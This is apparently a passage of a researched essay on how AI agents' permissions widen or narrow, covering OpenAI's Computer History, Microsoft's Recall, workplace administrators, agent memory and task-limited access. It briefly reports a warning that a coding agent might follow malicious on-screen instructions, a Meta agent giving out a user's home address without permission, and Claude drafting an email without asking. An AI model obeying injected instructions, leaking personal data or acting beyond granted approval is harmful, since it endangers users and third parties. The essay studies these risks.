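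In August 2026, OpenAI released its own version of the idea, a feature of ChatGPT's Mac app called Computer History. OpenAI says it lets ChatGPT learn from "everything you do on your computer". The feature records typing, clicks and switches between apps, but not the screen or sound, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*. An earlier preview did use the screen, and OpenAI warned in *Chronicle* that its coding agent might follow malicious instructions displayed there.

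Similar features still reached the market after the criticism of Recall, but the criticism may have influenced their defaults. Computer History is off until the user turns it on and chooses which apps and websites to include. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* advises people to pause it during communications unless the others involved have agreed. As with Amazon's Bee, those others depend on the user to ask for their consent.

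### What made the companies narrow permissions

Google and Apple mostly restricted other companies' apps. A phone maker that adds a consent prompt gets a more trustworthy phone, while the app's developer bears most of the burden. Microsoft may be starting to restrict apps this way too, since a test version of Windows 11 released in October 2026 has more detailed app permissions, according to WinFuture's *App-Rechte und Design* (2026).

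Apple and Google were less strict with themselves than with other companies. In March 2025, the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had applied its tracking rule, partly because the rule burdened outside publishers more than Apple. In 2022, Google paid 40 US states $391.5 million to settle claims that it had misled people who thought they had turned off its location tracking. The claims covered the years when Google was making other companies' apps ask users for access to their location.

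Recall needs a different explanation because Microsoft restricted its own product. A visible flaw was probably the main cause. Researchers could examine the files on an ordinary computer and demonstrate the theft, and people without technical training could see why stolen pictures of a bank account would be a problem. Microsoft could also change the default easily because it had not yet released the feature.

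Competition over privacy probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the other causes. iPhones already had prompts for several sensitive permissions before 2015, so Google may have been catching up. Apple was already advertising its respect for privacy before 2019, but it made Siri review opt-in that year only after a leak.

Microsoft planned to bring Recall to the European Economic Area later than elsewhere. Computer History isn't available there, in Switzerland or in the UK, according to TweakTown. European privacy law is a likely reason, although technical or commercial delays could also explain this.

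### When the maker of an agent sets its permissions

An agent's maker has less reason to restrict it than Apple had to restrict Facebook. The ChatGPT app on an iPhone still needs the user's permission, through Apple's prompt, to use the microphone. But if the user links a mailbox to ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers can fetch the mail without going through the phone, so Apple's prompts don't apply. Google and Microsoft each own both an operating system and an assistant, so limiting what assistants may do would also hurt their own products.

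The services that agents connect to could take over part of the phone maker's role. A mailbox provider can decide which data a connected agent may read, and Amazon has gone to court to keep Perplexity's shopping tool out of its customers' accounts. But these companies also sell their own products, so they are likely to be strictest with rivals' agents. That would protect a user's data from some companies but leave her with fewer assistants to choose from.

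Academic work on agent permissions mostly ignores risks from the agent's provider. Michael and Roesner found that all but one of the 21 systems they reviewed assume the provider is benign. Such systems may protect a user from a malicious email or a faulty tool, but they don't address what happens if the provider changes a default.

Flaws in an agent's visible actions can still lead its maker to narrow its permissions. A researcher can send an agent a deceptive email and publish what it does next, but this won't show her which employees can open the agent's stored memories, just as nobody outside Amazon could see how many of its staff had access to Alexa recordings. Outside testing is therefore more likely to limit what agents do than how long their makers keep data or who can read it.

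A rival could sell a more private agent, and some customers would pay for it, but the record so far is not encouraging. Anthropic was more cautious than its competitors about memory and training, but it loosened its rules on both in 2025. European law applies to agents too, though EU member states support changes that would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data.

### How the differences affect widening

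Agents also differ from speakers in ways that could push permissions in either direction.

| Difference | Smart speaker | AI agent | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Usually an unwanted recording | May send, buy or delete something | Slows wider powers to act |
| Logs | Short requests and replies | Documents read and steps taken | Helps users limit actions, but adds to stored data |
| Administrators | Rare at home | Common at work | Slows widening at work, with exceptions |
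| Memory | Preferences and routines | Years of conversations and work | Makes widening easier |
| Added access | Often a separate convenience | Can be combined with earlier access | Encourages widening |

People often never learn about a false activation, but they are likely to notice when an agent does something wrong. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 report in the *Guardian* that Meta's agent, Muse, gave out a user's home address without permission, and that a buyer then came to his house. A mistake like that gives a user a strong reason to withdraw a permission. It would also be easier to sue over than an Alexa recording that no person ever heard.

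An agent's maker may instead treat an error as a reason to widen the agent's access. If an agent messages the wrong Anna, its maker can argue that the agent would have chosen correctly with access to the user's contacts. The same mistake could then lead to both tighter limits on sending messages and wider access to data.

Logs help users and investigators find such errors. When Claude created an email draft without asking, Michael and Roesner could see in their browser's technical log that the software had marked the action as not needing approval. Most people will never open that log, though a company could show the same information in plain language. But a useful log of an agent's work also records its user's life in detail. Amazon argued that it needed recordings to improve Alexa, and that argument would be stronger for logs that show which tasks an agent got wrong.

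Workplace administrators can refuse a feature for thousands of people at once. GeekWire reported that the University of Pennsylvania's security office urged its administrators to disable Recall. Microsoft lets administrators block Recall's pictures but not turn them on for someone else, which is about the best arrangement for an employee. On OpenAI's business accounts, employees can choose Computer History only after an administrator allows it. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft stops aggressive AI push on Windows 11*, complaints from business customers also led Microsoft to test an easier way for administrators to remove Copilot, its AI assistant.

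But an administrator works for the employer. She might block an agent that could leak trade secrets and approve one that records how quickly staff work. Business customers don't always get the narrower setting either, since OpenAI turned dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise. A household has no administrator, so this difference does little to help Nora, who has four connected accounts.

An agent's memory makes it harder to leave when the terms get worse. A speaker owner who dislikes a new default can buy another brand and reconnect the lights in an afternoon. A person who leaves an agent may lose what it has learned about her projects, family and habits. She might also have to rebuild any automations that Computer History made from tasks she repeats. Makers could reduce this problem by letting people transfer the agent's memories to a rival in a usable form.

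The most important difference may be that access becomes more valuable to an agent as it gains more of it. A speaker that can already play music gains little from a skill that plays rain sounds. With an agent, as in Nora's case, each new account adds more combinations than the last. The useful ones give people a good reason to grant another permission just as doing so becomes riskier, even if the maker doesn't trick them. This favours the feature hypothesis over the idea that permissions widen mainly because people aren't paying attention.

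### Does an agent need access to everything?

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, argues that useful agents threaten the separation between apps. At the South by Southwest conference in March 2025, she gave the example of an agent that finds a concert, buys tickets, puts the date in a calendar and tells the user's friends.

To do all this, the agent needs access to a browser, a payment card, the calendar and a messaging app. Whittaker said it would need "something that looks like root permission", meaning control over the whole device, and would probably have to read the data unencrypted. The data would also leave the device, because a model capable of the work would almost certainly run in the cloud. In her view, this breaks down the barrier between apps and the operating system that keeps one app from reading another's data.

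Phone permissions depend on that barrier. A prompt about the calendar makes sense because the calendar is separate from the messages, and a user can grant access to one without the other. If an agent can operate every app as the user does, refusing individual permissions protects much less. Encryption offers little help either, since Signal protects a message in transit but has to display it in readable form on the recipient's phone. One person's agent could then read what everybody else in a group chat wrote.

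Whittaker has an interest in this dispute because Signal's main selling point is that outsiders can't read its messages, but Signal has also acted on the concern. In May 2025 it began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default so that Recall could not save people's chats. Microsoft had given app developers no better way to keep Recall out, so Signal used a setting designed for copyrighted material. This protects Signal's users on Windows only because Recall respects the setting.

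One reply is that an agent can get access for a single task. To plan a trip to a concert, it might need only the user's availability on Friday evening, the names of two friends to invite and an $80 spending limit. It wouldn't need old messages or the rest of the calendar. Michael and Roesner describe a proposed system called MiniScope, which calculates the smallest set of permissions a task requires. Other systems label data as private or public and stop private data from reaching tools cleared only for public data.

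Task limits counter the claim that an agent must have root permission, and current assistants that connect to accounts one by one already work without it. They are less convincing for an agent that runs all day and looks for ways to help, because nobody can list its tasks in advance. To notice that an internet bill has gone up, such an agent has to read the bill before anyone has given it a task. Good limits also differ between people. A rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines would block someone who books through a small travel agency. Eleven of the systems in the review define their rules formally, but none comes with a proof that the software enforces them correctly.

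The other reply is to keep the data on the device. This addresses Whittaker's concern about the cloud, and Recall shows that a company can build a searchable history without receiving it. But local storage doesn't restore the separation between apps. Hagenah's tool could take material from many apps at once because Recall had already collected it in one place. A local agent that books a table or answers a message must also send some information off the device, and it may send the wrong information.

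Unlike task limits alone, running an agent locally also limits what its maker can do with the data later. A company that never receives someone's messages can't train on them or show them to reviewers after changing its terms. But it could still move the processing to the cloud, as Amazon did when it withdrew local processing from Echo owners. Microsoft's tests of Context Vault with cloud models suggest it hasn't settled on local processing either.
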